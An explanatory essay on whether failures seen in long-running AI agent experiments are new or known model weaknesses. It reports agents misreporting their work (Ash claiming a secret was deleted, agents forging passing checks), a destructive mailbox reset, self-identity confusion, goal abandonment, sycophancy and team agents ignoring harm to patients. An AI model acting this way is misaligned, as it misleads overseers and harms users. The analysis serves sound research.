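# Are the failures of AI agents in open-world experiments new kinds of failure or known model weaknesses?

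## The experiments, the three failures and what "new" could mean

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Unlike a chatbot, which replies to a question and stops, an agent can send an email, read the reply, change a price and check its bank balance, and it carries on until the task ends or somebody switches it off. Since early 2025, several groups have left agents running in real settings for days, weeks or months, with loosely worded goals such as making a profit from a shop or raising money for charity, and then studied the logs. Some of the agents did useful work, but some also claimed to be human, built plans on people and documents that never existed, or dropped the goals that their operators had set.

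Researchers disagree about whether these failures are new. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and a shared chat server. They argue that the failures they saw are "not just the well-known weaknesses of language models in isolation" and that they appear when a model has tools, a memory and several people to answer to. The opposite view is that a long run only gives old weaknesses more chances to appear, since models also state falsehoods, flatter their users, lose track of long texts and ignore instructions in short tests. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) takes a middle position, that agent failures combine familiar weaknesses with the effects of acting over many steps. For instance, a hallucination can cause a wrong tool call and then affect what the agent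 does later.

The answer matters in practice because long trials are slow and often expensive. If an afternoon of short tests would reveal the weakness behind every failure in these trials, the trials add little as a way to discover failures.

### How an agent outlasts its context window

Developers measure a model's text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is all the text that a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls it a "working memory". Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million tokens for the newest Claude models and 200,000, or about 500 pages, for older ones. Neither is enough for a long run, which takes hundreds or thousands of steps over hours to months. *Open-World Evaluations for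 Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the transcripts of long tasks can reach hundreds of millions of tokens.

A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and memory files that developers build around a model to make it an agent. Binksmith describes a typical one in *How the AI Village works*. At each step, the scaffold assembles a prompt from fixed instructions about the agent's situation and tools, the agent's own notes, and the most recent events. The model replies with a single action in a set format, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to a colleague. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot of the result and puts it into the next prompt.

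As an agent's history grows, the scaffold eventually has to leave some of it out of the context window. The crudest method keeps only the most recent part. Other methods are meant to preserve the gist. Anthropic describes compaction, which replaces the window's contents with a summary, and tool-result clearing, which deletes bulky outputs that the agent can fetch again but keeps a record that it requested them. An agent can also write notes to storage outside the window and read them later.

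All of these methods lose information, and it is hard to choose what to discard. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that irreversible decisions about what to keep can lead to failures, because nobody knows in advance which tokens later steps will need. The system it describes keeps a full log outside the context window for the agent to search. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes a loss that is harder to notice, in which enough rounds of summary remove the doubts about a conclusion. For example, a note that a document "seems to have gone out" can become, two summaries later, a note that it went out.

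With this design, the model itself retains nothing from earlier in the run. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". At any given step, the model therefore receives a month of operation as one prompt. Any effect of a long run on an agent's behavior comes through the text in that prompt: the notes, the summaries, the record of earlier actions and the messages from other people and agents.

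### Two experiments in the world and one simulation

Kapoor and colleagues named trials of this sort "open-world evaluations". They list five features, none of which is decisive alone: a live setting with real users or services, a task that would take a person days or weeks, a small number of tasks, permission for humans to help the agent past incidental obstacles, and a close reading of the logs instead of a single score. They also concede that such trials typically have a sample of one, that other groups cannot repeat them exactly, and that the written accounts often come only from the people who ran them. Two of their examples, Project Vend and the AI Village, supply most of the evidence about the disputed failures.

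In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, made the agent, nicknamed Claudius, the owner of a vending machine. It instructed Claudius to generate profits by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It also described Claudius as "a digital agent" and explained that people at Andon Labs could restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee.

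Claudius could search the web, send emails, set the prices at the checkout and talk with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It decided what to sell, what to charge and when to reorder. It also had tools for keeping notes, such as balances and projected cash flow, because the full history of the shop would have overflowed the context window.

The goods, customers and losses were real, but parts of the setting were staged. The email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without making this apparent to the agent. Claudius's instructions mentioned email, but its conversations ran through Slack. The customers worked for an AI company, so they were not a cross-section of the public, and they immediately tried to get the agent to misbehave.

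The AI Village is larger and looser. AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025. It began with four agents running for two hours a day, and Kozobarich reports that by 2026 it had grown to 27 agents running for eight. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. Each agent has its own computer with internet access and a Google account, and they all share a group chat. In a review of the first nine months, the AI Village team counts 16 goals and 19 models. The agents spent 20 to 80 hours on each goal. They raised money for charity, organised a live event in a park, sold their own merchandise and played a chess tournament.

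Agents in the Village carry memory between sessions by writing notes. Every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to write down what it wants to keep. The agent then starts a new session with these notes added to the end of its existing memory. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to condense it. The notes persist from one goal to the next, so an agent may be working from text it wrote months earlier and has condensed many times since. The agent doesn't rely on these notes to remember its current goal, because the system prompt includes a reminder.

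The organisers now seldom intervene. They send a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more in a week. In the first months, however, any viewer could write in the group chat, and according to Binksmith viewers helped the agents out of difficulties, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. A human prompt may therefore partly explain an odd episode from that period. A deeper limit, which the organisers acknowledge, is that each model has one persistent instance with one accumulated memory, so nobody can tell whether a behaviour is a trait of the model or an accident of its notes. The organisers describe what happens in the Village as existence proofs and advise caution in generalising from it.

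The remaining source, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), describes a simulation and serves only as a comparison. It was built at Andon Labs before Project Vend, which Anthropic presents as the attempt to see how the simulated research translates to the physical world. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. When it writes to a real wholesaler, another model, GPT-4o, composes a plausible reply from real data about that company. A formula simulates customer demand, lowering sales as prices rise and adjusting them for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer. A sub-agent with its own tools carries out the simulated physical tasks.

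Each tool use moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay its fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end. In most runs the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, and it has three kinds of searchable storage to compensate. Backlund and Petersson ran every model five times, and a run usually took five to ten hours.

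These runs have many steps, but no real person or money is at stake and a program does the scoring. The simulation gives its designers more control, since they know when each delivery arrived, can run the same business again with the same model, and can change the size of the memory while keeping everything else the same. When a failure from the office shop or the Village also appears in Vending-Bench, the staged emails and mischievous customers cannot fully explain it.

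### The failures in dispute

Identity confusion means that an agent acts on a false account of what it is, or of which messages and actions are its own. Claudius, for example, told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

An invented narrative is a false story that an agent extends over many steps and acts on. In the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated a 93-person contact list for an event, and the other agents treated it as real and wasted more than eight hours on it.

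Goal abandonment means that an agent stops pursuing its assigned goal while still able to pursue it, as when o3 and GPT-5 neglected the Village's goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks.

All three definitions describe behaviour without specifying its cause. One episode can also fit more than one definition, because a story an agent makes up about its past may include a false account of what the agent is.

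### Four weaknesses that short tests already show

A model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were fact. For example, a chatbot asked for a court ruling on rental deposits might give the name and year of a case that no court ever heard. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) places hallucination among the errors that arise inside the model even when the prompt is correct. Agents also make this kind of error, and it doesn't need a new category when they do. For a time, Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist.

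Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please whoever it is talking to. For example, if a user replies "I think that's wrong" to a correct sum, the chatbot may apologise and change the result. Claudius let customers talk it into discount codes and gave some goods away. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

Long-context degradation is a model's loss of accuracy as the text it is given grows longer. A chatbot that can find the notice period in a two-page lease may miss the same clause in a 300-page bundle. Anthropic calls this "context rot" in its guide for developers and describes it as a general property of models that appears before the context window is full. It therefore differs from the forgetting that occurs when a scaffold removes text from the window.

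Weak instruction following is a model's failure to follow an instruction that is still in its context. For example, a user asks for one paragraph without bullet points and gets a bulleted list. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) reports a similar failure in agents, which sometimes break the required output format and so fail a task however good their answer is. Goal abandonment fits this definition only when the goal is still in the agent's context. An agent that drifts from a goal its prompt repeats at every step has a different problem from one whose notes have lost the goal.

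### Four tests of novelty

People who call a failure new may mean several things, and much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish them. People use at least four tests of whether a failure is new, though seldom under these names.

On the symptom test, a failure is new if it looks unlike anything people have seen before. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their faults, used a similar test in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). It defined novel failure modes as those that are unique to agents and that nobody has observed in other generative AI systems. The white paper itself, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, classifies both hallucinations and the misinterpretation of instructions as "existing", and says that existing failures matter more in agents because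 the risk is greater. This classification deserves only moderate weight because, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the first version was largely forward-looking and drew on interviews, threat modelling and early experience.

The result of the symptom test depends on how broadly one describes the failure. Claudius's promise to deliver in a blazer is a failure as old as chatbots if described as "a false statement about itself", but it has no precedent if described as "a shopkeeping program plans a delivery on foot". Neither description is wrong, so the test cannot settle much by itself.

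Under the cause test, a failure is new if a process absent from short runs produces it. Symptoms are a poor guide to cause because, as *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) observes, a single failed step can cascade, and the problem an observer finally notices may be far from the original error. Shapira and colleagues argue from cause when they discuss an agent that mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself. They attribute the confusion to the combination of several agents and a shared channel, which a lone chatbot never faces.

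A loose version of the cause test would make every agent failure new, because every agent runs in a loop and no single exchange does. The run reaches the model only as a prompt, so a stricter version would count a failure as new only if the run built up a kind of prompt that no short test contains, for instance by feeding the agent's errors back to it or by summarising its summaries. If a researcher could easily have written such a prompt on the first day, the failure did not depend on the long run and would not count as new.

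Under the predictability test, a failure is new if short tests would not have led anyone to expect it. Hindsight can easily bias this judgment. The AI Village team writes that its agents' invented partnerships with charities, their unsolicited emails and their use of a chess program in the tournament "could have been foreseen", but adds that the severity of a failure and the form it takes are hard to predict. Somebody who knows that models hallucinate can predict that a shopkeeping agent will eventually state a falsehood, but predicting how often, when and with what damage is harder. A fair version of the test would need forecasts written before the run.

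Under the remedy test, a failure is new if it persists after the known weaknesses are fixed. Shapira and colleagues make a related distinction between contingent failures, which better engineering can probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may require a different architecture. Anthropic thought that better tools and prompts and more capable models could fix or reduce many of Claudius's failures. But Cemri and colleagues, cited in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), studied more than 1,600 annotated transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks and concluded that better base models alone will not remove all the failures they listed. Those transcripts come from teams of agents, so the conclusion applies more to the Village than to a single agent running a shop.

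In practice, the remedy test is the hardest to run cleanly because a new model hallucinates less, follows instructions better and handles longer texts all at once. If a failure disappears with the new model, it is hard to tell which improvement removed it. A failure that persists is more informative, provided that short tests confirm the suspected weakness was repaired.

The tests can give different results for the same failure. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, which some people called "context anxiety". The symptom is old, since chatbot users have also received half-finished work, but the cause is new, because a short exchange never comes near the limit. Short tests of the model would not have revealed the habit either, although an earlier version of Anthropic's *Context windows* explains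 that Sonnet 4.5 receives a running count of its remaining tokens, and a careful reader might have guessed the effect from that. The remedy test gives no clear result. The engineers first had the scaffold reset the context, and then found that the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not have the habit. They did not say which change in the model had removed it.

Vending-Bench shows the opposite combination. One agent tried to report its $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, which looks unlike anything in an ordinary chat, but its problems began when it wrongly assumed that a delivery had already arrived.

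## The case that long runs produce new kinds of failure

Researchers who call these failures new point to what surrounds the model: its memory, its tools, and the people and other agents it deals with. Shapira and colleagues make the fullest case in *Agents of Chaos*, where they call the failures "emergent".

### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a language model to messaging channels, files and a scheduler. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a rented server) with 20 gigabytes of storage and almost no limits on the commands it could run. The agents talked mostly on Discord, a chat service, with their owners, other researchers and in some cases each other.

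The agents' memory consisted of text files. OpenClaw inserts several of these files into the prompt at every turn, including the agent's operating instructions and a description of its character. The agent can rewrite all of them, and it also keeps a daily log and a file of long-term facts.

During the two weeks in February 2026, some of the twenty researchers tried to break the agents, while others made ordinary requests. Shapira and colleagues count ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour on their project page. Many of the vulnerabilities involve an attacker getting past an agent's safeguards. The cases most relevant to whether the failures are new are those in which an agent misreported what it had done or greatly overreacted.

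### What the agents reported and what they had done

Natalie Shapira, who was not Ash's owner, asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret and later to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When Shapira kept pressing, Ash offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved this twice. Ash ran the reset, lost access to its mailbox and claimed the secret was gone. Its owner, Chris Wendler, then found the email still in the account on the provider's website, because the reset had affected only the software on Ash's machine.

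On another occasion, a researcher asked Ash to write a timestamp into a file and keep checking whether the file had gone stale. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left both programs running. After a warning from Doug, Mira announced that it would stop carrying out one researcher's file requests, but Shapira and colleagues could not find the new policy in its memory files. If Mira never wrote the policy down, its promise would not carry over to a new session.

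Chatbots also make false statements about themselves. Shapira and colleagues argue that an agent's false report is worse because it becomes a record of a system's state, which people and programs may act on. Anyone who believed Ash's report would have seen no reason to change the password.

Agents other than these six have the same habit. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies the mistakes in failed runs of software engineering and computer-use tasks. In 72.6% of those runs, the agent carried on after its mistake, either taking new actions or declaring the task done. When nothing was visibly broken, the agent caught its mistake in only about one run in seven.

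The clearest case of a disproportionate response began when Ash published an account of its first week of emailing, which named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained in the public channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name, which would have been a reasonable remedy. He rejected this and every later offer, and Ash kept offering more. It deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, offered to delete the main memory file (then withdrew the offer), and finally agreed to leave the server. It announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but replied again whenever somebody new addressed it.

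### Social coherence

Shapira and colleagues group these episodes as failures of "social coherence", meaning that an agent does not keep a consistent account over time of what it is, who the others are, and what the setting of a conversation implies. For example, Ash posted in a public Discord channel that it would reply "silently via email only".

*Agents of Chaos* explains the failures mainly by two things the agents lacked. The first is a stakeholder model, a representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is talking to, who else its actions will affect and what it owes each of them. OpenClaw's prompt names an owner, but the agents had no reliable way to rank the owner's interests above a stranger's demands. They tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively. Ash spent over an hour promising to leave the server, then dropped the plan as soon as Wendler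 told it that the server belonged to it.

The agents also lacked a self-model, a representation of their own abilities and limits that would let them recognise when to hand a task back. Ash agreed to leave a server, though only an administrator could remove it. When Shapira asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, each started a file that grew with every exchange, and neither warned the owner about the storage. After she sent ten emails with attachments of about ten megabytes each, the email server stopped working. Shapira and colleagues use a six-level scale of autonomy by Reuth Mirsky, one of the paper's authors. They judge that the agents took actions suited to level four, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, but had only the understanding of level two. An agent at level three would notice that a situation exceeded its competence and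 pass control to a human.

These terms describe behaviour. Shapira and colleagues state that they make no claims about what the models represent internally, so "no self-model" names a pattern in the logs, not a known mechanism. The pattern could be new and still come from an old weakness. For example, a model that is poor at tracking who knows what would also show that weakness in a short test about characters in a story, and the paper cites studies in which models do badly at predicting how people will act on their beliefs.

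### The argument from persistent state

The individual cases support a more general argument, which doesn't depend on any particular account of what the agents lacked:

1. A chatbot that answers one question leaves behind only its text, so a tester can judge it from the prompt and the reply.
2. Memory, tools and other parties give an agent's actions lasting effects, such as a changed file, a lost mailbox or a false belief in a colleague's notes.
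3. Some failures consist of a mismatch between what the agent says or does and this lasting state. Ash's report was false because an email was still in a mailbox.
4. A test with no mailbox, no memory and no second party cannot contain such a failure, however often the tester repeats it.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in terms of software design in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works. Developers usually build and test agents as episodic systems, which take a task, finish it and reset. Testers can judge such an agent by checking that its prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorised, because earlier tasks don't affect it. Once an agent keeps state between tasks, old records affect what it does next. A summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher, or a routine that worked once can run again in a situation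 it no longer fits. Checking the current prompt won't reveal a fault in an old record. Ding and colleagues call the change "a qualitative shift, not a quantitative one" and conclude that it creates a class of failures which episodic evaluation "is not built to see".

They make the point most sharply with rules that an agent with lasting memory should obey. One rule, deletion propagation, is that when an agent deletes an item, it should also delete the copies and summaries derived from it. An agent that resets after every task obeys this rule trivially, because nothing survives the reset. An agent with several layers of memory can break it, and Ash came close to a textbook violation. It removed the researchers' names from its files and declared that "the record is gone", but the conversation history in its current session still contained them. Another researcher then caught it acknowledging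 that it knew the man who had complained.

Because state persists, one error can also lead to another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists dependent errors among the problems that arise because the consequences of each of an agent's decisions carry forward. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that in software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the gap may reflect difficulty, since a hard stretch of a task would produce several errors in a row even if none of them caused the next.

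The argument holds against tests that consist of one question and one answer, but short tests can take other forms. A tester could put an email in a mailbox, ask an agent without a delete tool to get rid of it, and stop after ten steps. That test would take minutes and could well reproduce Ash's false report. The argument shows that a test needs state, and a long run is only one way to produce it. Long runs are hard to replace, though, when the state is months of rewritten notes.

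Not everyone who takes memory failures seriously considers them new. Microsoft's AI Red Team lists memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information for an agent to recall later, among the existing failures that agents make worse. It reserves "novel" for failures such as one agent impersonating another. Ding and colleagues, however, treat poisoned memory as a prime example of what persistence adds. Neither disputes what happens in such an attack, but they disagree about what counts as a new kind of failure.

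### How much the cases can support

Shapira and colleagues openly chose cases to fit their thesis, writing that their focus "was not on generic model weaknesses already documented in the literature". They counted a flaw in the model as relevant only if it affected the safety or security of real users, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. A sample chosen this way will consist largely of failures that involve memory, tools and other people, so it cannot show what share of all the failures in those two weeks were of this kind.

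Shapira and colleagues also trace several of their cases to familiar sources. They suggest that Ash's escalating concessions came from training that rewards helpfulness and responsiveness to distress, which is close to the usual explanation of sycophancy. They describe Ash's inability to stop replying as a fault that agents "inherit" from language models, and they present the episode of the secret as an extension of earlier findings that models reason badly about what to reveal to whom. Some of the damage also came from inadequate tools, since Ash would have had no reason to reset anything if it had had a working delete button. They maintain, however, that better engineering will not remove every failure they found.

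The study is also hard to use as evidence about long runs. The agents were live for two weeks, but humans started most of their actions, and the agents rarely used the scheduler to work on their own. For about six minutes, Flux mistook its own messages for a twin's. In another test, a researcher told two agents to keep answering each other, and they stopped after about an hour. Some early coverage reported a much longer exchange. Boran (2026), in *AI agents aren’t going rogue, they’re just bad at following instructions*, put it at nine days or more, but the current version of the paper has replaced that figure. Time did matter in the quarrel over the published names, but mostly because the quarrel drew on a week of accumulated notes.

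Boran's column offers a plainer reading of the whole study. She compares Ash to somebody who smashes a filing cabinet because they can't find the shredder, and she blames overconfidence for what people on social media saw as sabotage. In her headline she presents the failures as known weaknesses, but her conclusion is nearer to the paper's. She worries that people give agents access to email and servers without reliable ways to check who is asking, what that person is allowed to do and whether an action can be undone. Those are faults in how people set up the agents, and even a model that followed instructions perfectly would still need to know whose instructions to follow.

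Shapira and colleagues answer the complaint about sampling by arguing that showing a system is robust takes a great deal of evidence, while showing it is vulnerable takes "only a single concrete counterexample". They did not set out to estimate rates. They are right about vulnerability, since one agent that wrecks its owner's email setup and reports success is enough to refute the claim that such agents don't do that. But to show that a failure is new, a researcher has to show that it goes away when the memory, the tools or the other parties are removed, and the study made no such comparison.

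### Several agents together

Better comparisons exist for one part of the setting, the presence of other agents. The AI Village team writes that running several agents together "can create new failure modes". Its main example is that hallucinations spread when agents agree with each other, as o3's imaginary contact list did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken interfaces also led other agents to doubt their own computers. Kozobarich adds that colleagues can write an invented detail into their own documents and base decisions on it.

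The Village organisers attribute the spread to hallucination and sycophancy, both known model weaknesses. But they also ran one goal, a contest to play as many games as possible, with and without the group chat. With the chat, agents announced which games they were winning, and others copied their choices. The copying spoiled the contest, but the agents that did it scored more than they would have alone. Without the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it found.

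Other researchers report similar group effects. Flint (2026) reviews experiments in which groups of models behaved differently from single models, often for the better. For example, pairs that debated a question became more accurate (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*). But Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents "might compound into unwanted global outcomes".

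The strongest controlled evidence comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but the data made it impossible to do both. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager split it among eight coders. The manager and coders all ran on the same model. The researchers repeated each arrangement about thirty times.

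The programs that teams built missed many more sepsis patients than those a single agent built. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot forecast how a team of agents will behave from tests of one such agent alone.

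Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules and seldom tested the finished program for harm. When they noticed harm, they often ignored it or treated it as somebody else's job. Giving one coder authority over the safety of the whole system, and adding a written safety specification, brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. This remedy did not change the model, so the cause lay at least partly in how the work was divided.

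None of the four known weaknesses easily explains this result. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible instruction following, so the same habit might well have counted as a strength in a short test. But the experiment is evidence about teams, not duration, because the agents were building one small program rather than running a business for a month.

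## The case that the failures are known weaknesses, alone or combined

Claudius ran its shop without other agents, so experiments on teams provide little evidence about it. Many of its mistakes would be familiar to anyone who has used a chatbot. The simplest reading of the three disputed failures is that the four known weaknesses (hallucination, sycophancy, long-context degradation and weak instruction following) explain all of them, and that a long run only adds more opportunities to fail.

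Nobody appears to have defended this reading in full for all three failures, so its strongest form has to be reconstructed. Several commentators hold parts of it. Boran blames overconfidence and poor instruction following for the failures in *Agents of Chaos*. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026), compares an agent's chain of thousands of prompts to a game of telephone that ends in "a garbled version of your intended goal", but he allows that some of what such agents do may be "truly original".

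In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that Project Vend failed because language models lack a world model, a stable record of the things in some part of the world that a system updates as they change. A chess program, for example, stores the position of every piece. On his account, this deficit also causes hallucination, and Claudius claimed to wear business clothes because it had no record of what it was. But if Claudius never had such a record, it should have claimed to be human throughout the month, and the claims lasted only about a day. A permanent deficit can explain why the episode was possible, but not why it began on 31 March or ended on 1 April.

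### Reducing each failure

Claudius's identity confusion started with an ordinary hallucination: it reported discussing restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius kept to the story and then claimed that it had signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. Only a human could have done that, so later replies had to present Claudius as human to be consistent with the claim. The system prompt described Claudius as a digital agent, but a lot of more recent text now implied that it was human. On the reductive reading, the episode was a hallucination followed by a failure to follow the system prompt, and long-context degradation made that failure more likely.

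To invent a narrative, an agent must make a first false statement and have a reason to keep building on it. Agents make such statements in much shorter tasks. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examines 900 agent transcripts and finds that models repeatedly replace a missing item with a plausible alternative. *SCOPE* (2025) describes agents that respond to an error by making up data, writing phrases such as "Let's assume the file contains...". Once the made-up data is in the context, the agent can build on it in later steps as if it were real.

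*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* provides some evidence for this second stage. In the first third of a run, 58% of the mistakes were new, but in the last third only 39% were, and the rest followed from earlier mistakes. An elaborate story late in a run may therefore have started with an ordinary mistake. However, the runs averaged only about 30 steps, and about 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake that explained the failure.

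Goal abandonment reduces to weak instruction following, partly caused by long-context degradation. *Diagnosing with Insights* already lists the behaviour under names such as "instruction unfollowing", "premature termination" and "step loop", in which an agent repeats earlier steps for no reason. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that break a rule that is still in their context. In one example, a shopping agent that must buy only new goods applies the right filter, but after a long stretch of navigation it adds a renewed item to the cart. On this reading, an agent in the AI Village that spends weeks on a spreadsheet is making the same mistake on a larger scale.

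The argument for stopping there is that it is the simplest explanation. Short tests have already established the four weaknesses, and they persist in a long run because the model still receives a prompt and produces a reply at every step. They would cause some strange episodes even without any other cause, so anyone who proposes a new one has to find something that these weaknesses don't explain.

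A failure that rarely shows up in short tests isn't necessarily new. Suppose that a model says something false about itself once in every thousand replies on average, independently each time. A test of 50 replies would reveal the error about 5% of the time, and a run of 2,000 replies about 86% of the time. The error would seem specific to long runs, even though it was equally likely in every reply.

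*Locating Hidden Failures* also tested, in effect, whether existing categories cover agents' mistakes. It sorted 6,967 mistakes from agents' runs using a list of 88 types drawn up beforehand. Ten of the types never occurred, and the only hazard it reports as unanticipated was a cluster of agents that faked success, for instance by forging a passing check. This is evidence that the failures are known weaknesses, alone or combined, but it is only moderate evidence because the list was based partly on the literature on agents and on failed runs. A mistake could therefore fit the list without ever having appeared in a chatbot.

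### What Anthropic blamed

Anthropic's explanation of Claudius's business mistakes mostly reduces them to known weaknesses. Anthropic blamed the model's training as a helpful assistant and a lack of scaffolding, meaning more careful prompts and easier business tools. It thought Claudius needed better search and a system for keeping track of customers, and it called learning and memory "substantial challenges". It also expected general improvements in intelligence and long-context performance to help. For the longer term, it suggested training models specifically for business by rewarding sound decisions.

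These causes work together in the discount code episode. An employee questioned offering Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. An agent too eager to please would agree with the critic and then with the next customer who wanted a discount. If it also had a poor memory, it might not notice the contradiction.

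Other mistakes fit less well. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. An agent too willing to grant requests would likely have ordered the drinks at once. Poor planning is a better explanation, but it isn't one of the four weaknesses. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) lists planning, tool use, knowledge, instruction following and long context among the capabilities whose shortfalls cause agent failures. A reductionist can add planning to the list, but finding a match for a failure means less as the list grows.

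Anthropic did not extend its explanations to the identity episode. It noted that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, such as the use of Slack instead of email, but it wrote that "we do not understand what exactly triggered the identity confusion" and could not say how Claudius recovered. It said the episode showed how unpredictable models are "in long-context settings", but did not call it a new kind of failure. The people who ran the experiment did not attribute the episode to a hallucination and a neglected system prompt, so that explanation is a conjecture.

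### Old parts in new combinations

On a middle view, the weaknesses are old but agents combine them in new ways. In Microsoft's April 2025 taxonomy, which comes close to this view, Bryan and colleagues list ten novel failure modes and seventeen existing ones. Most of the novel ones are security failures, such as agent impersonation, and the rest are safety failures, such as the loss of knowledge within an organisation. The taxonomy has no separate entry for any of the three disputed failures.

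Bryan and colleagues at Microsoft left out of the existing class any failures that agents inherit from their models, unless the agent setting "adds a new element". They included hallucination because they thought it was an old weakness that changes in some way when a model can act. They explain the change as one of impact or likelihood, which is a reason to worry more about hallucination but not to classify it as a new kind of failure.

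In June 2026, after a year of attacking working agents, Microsoft added seven categories. They mostly cover ways an attacker can mislead or exploit an agent, for instance through its tools, the content it reads or other agents. That work confirmed some of Microsoft's predictions, disproved others and revealed failures it had not anticipated. Microsoft also warned that testing the model alone would miss some of these failures. But the update contains little about agents that go wrong without an attacker.

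*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 review, describes agent failures as familiar weaknesses combined with multi-step action, and explains what the action adds. Errors compound from step to step, and tools carry them into other systems. People check the work less often than the agent acts, so a mistake can continue for many steps before anyone sees it. Agents also affect one another and meet situations their designers did not expect. This is a sensible way to organise a survey, but the review does not test whether these conditions turn an old weakness into a new failure.

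*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) gives a more concrete account, based on an agent system that one person runs with an AI collaborator. During a week with five incidents, they asked whether the system had become too complex. Their incident reviews showed that "no individual failing part was complex". The faults included a link to a file, a one-line registry entry and a default setting. The system had 4,286 tests for its components, but tests covered only combinations that somebody had imagined. The case comes from a single system, and its faults lie in ordinary software around the models, so model weaknesses alone don't explain them.

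Wang and colleagues studied how the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and lengthened the tasks by adding steps or joining several tasks. Success held up or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. Planning errors and forgetting became more prominent as tasks grew.

Wang and colleagues sort the failures into seven categories. Four appear in both short and long tasks: trouble with a changing environment, misread instructions, false assumptions and bad plans. Three appear mainly in long tasks: neglected constraints, accumulated errors and information lost from memory. Failures that appear mainly in long tasks are not necessarily new. For example, neglecting a constraint that is still in the context is hard to distinguish from long-context degradation, which a tester can produce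 in a single reply by giving a model a very long prompt.

### System accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied failures of this sort in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In what he called a system accident, several faults, often trivial on their own, interact in a way the designers did not anticipate, whereas in a component failure accident they did anticipate the interaction. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow held that the real cause of a system accident is the structure of the system, not any individual fault.

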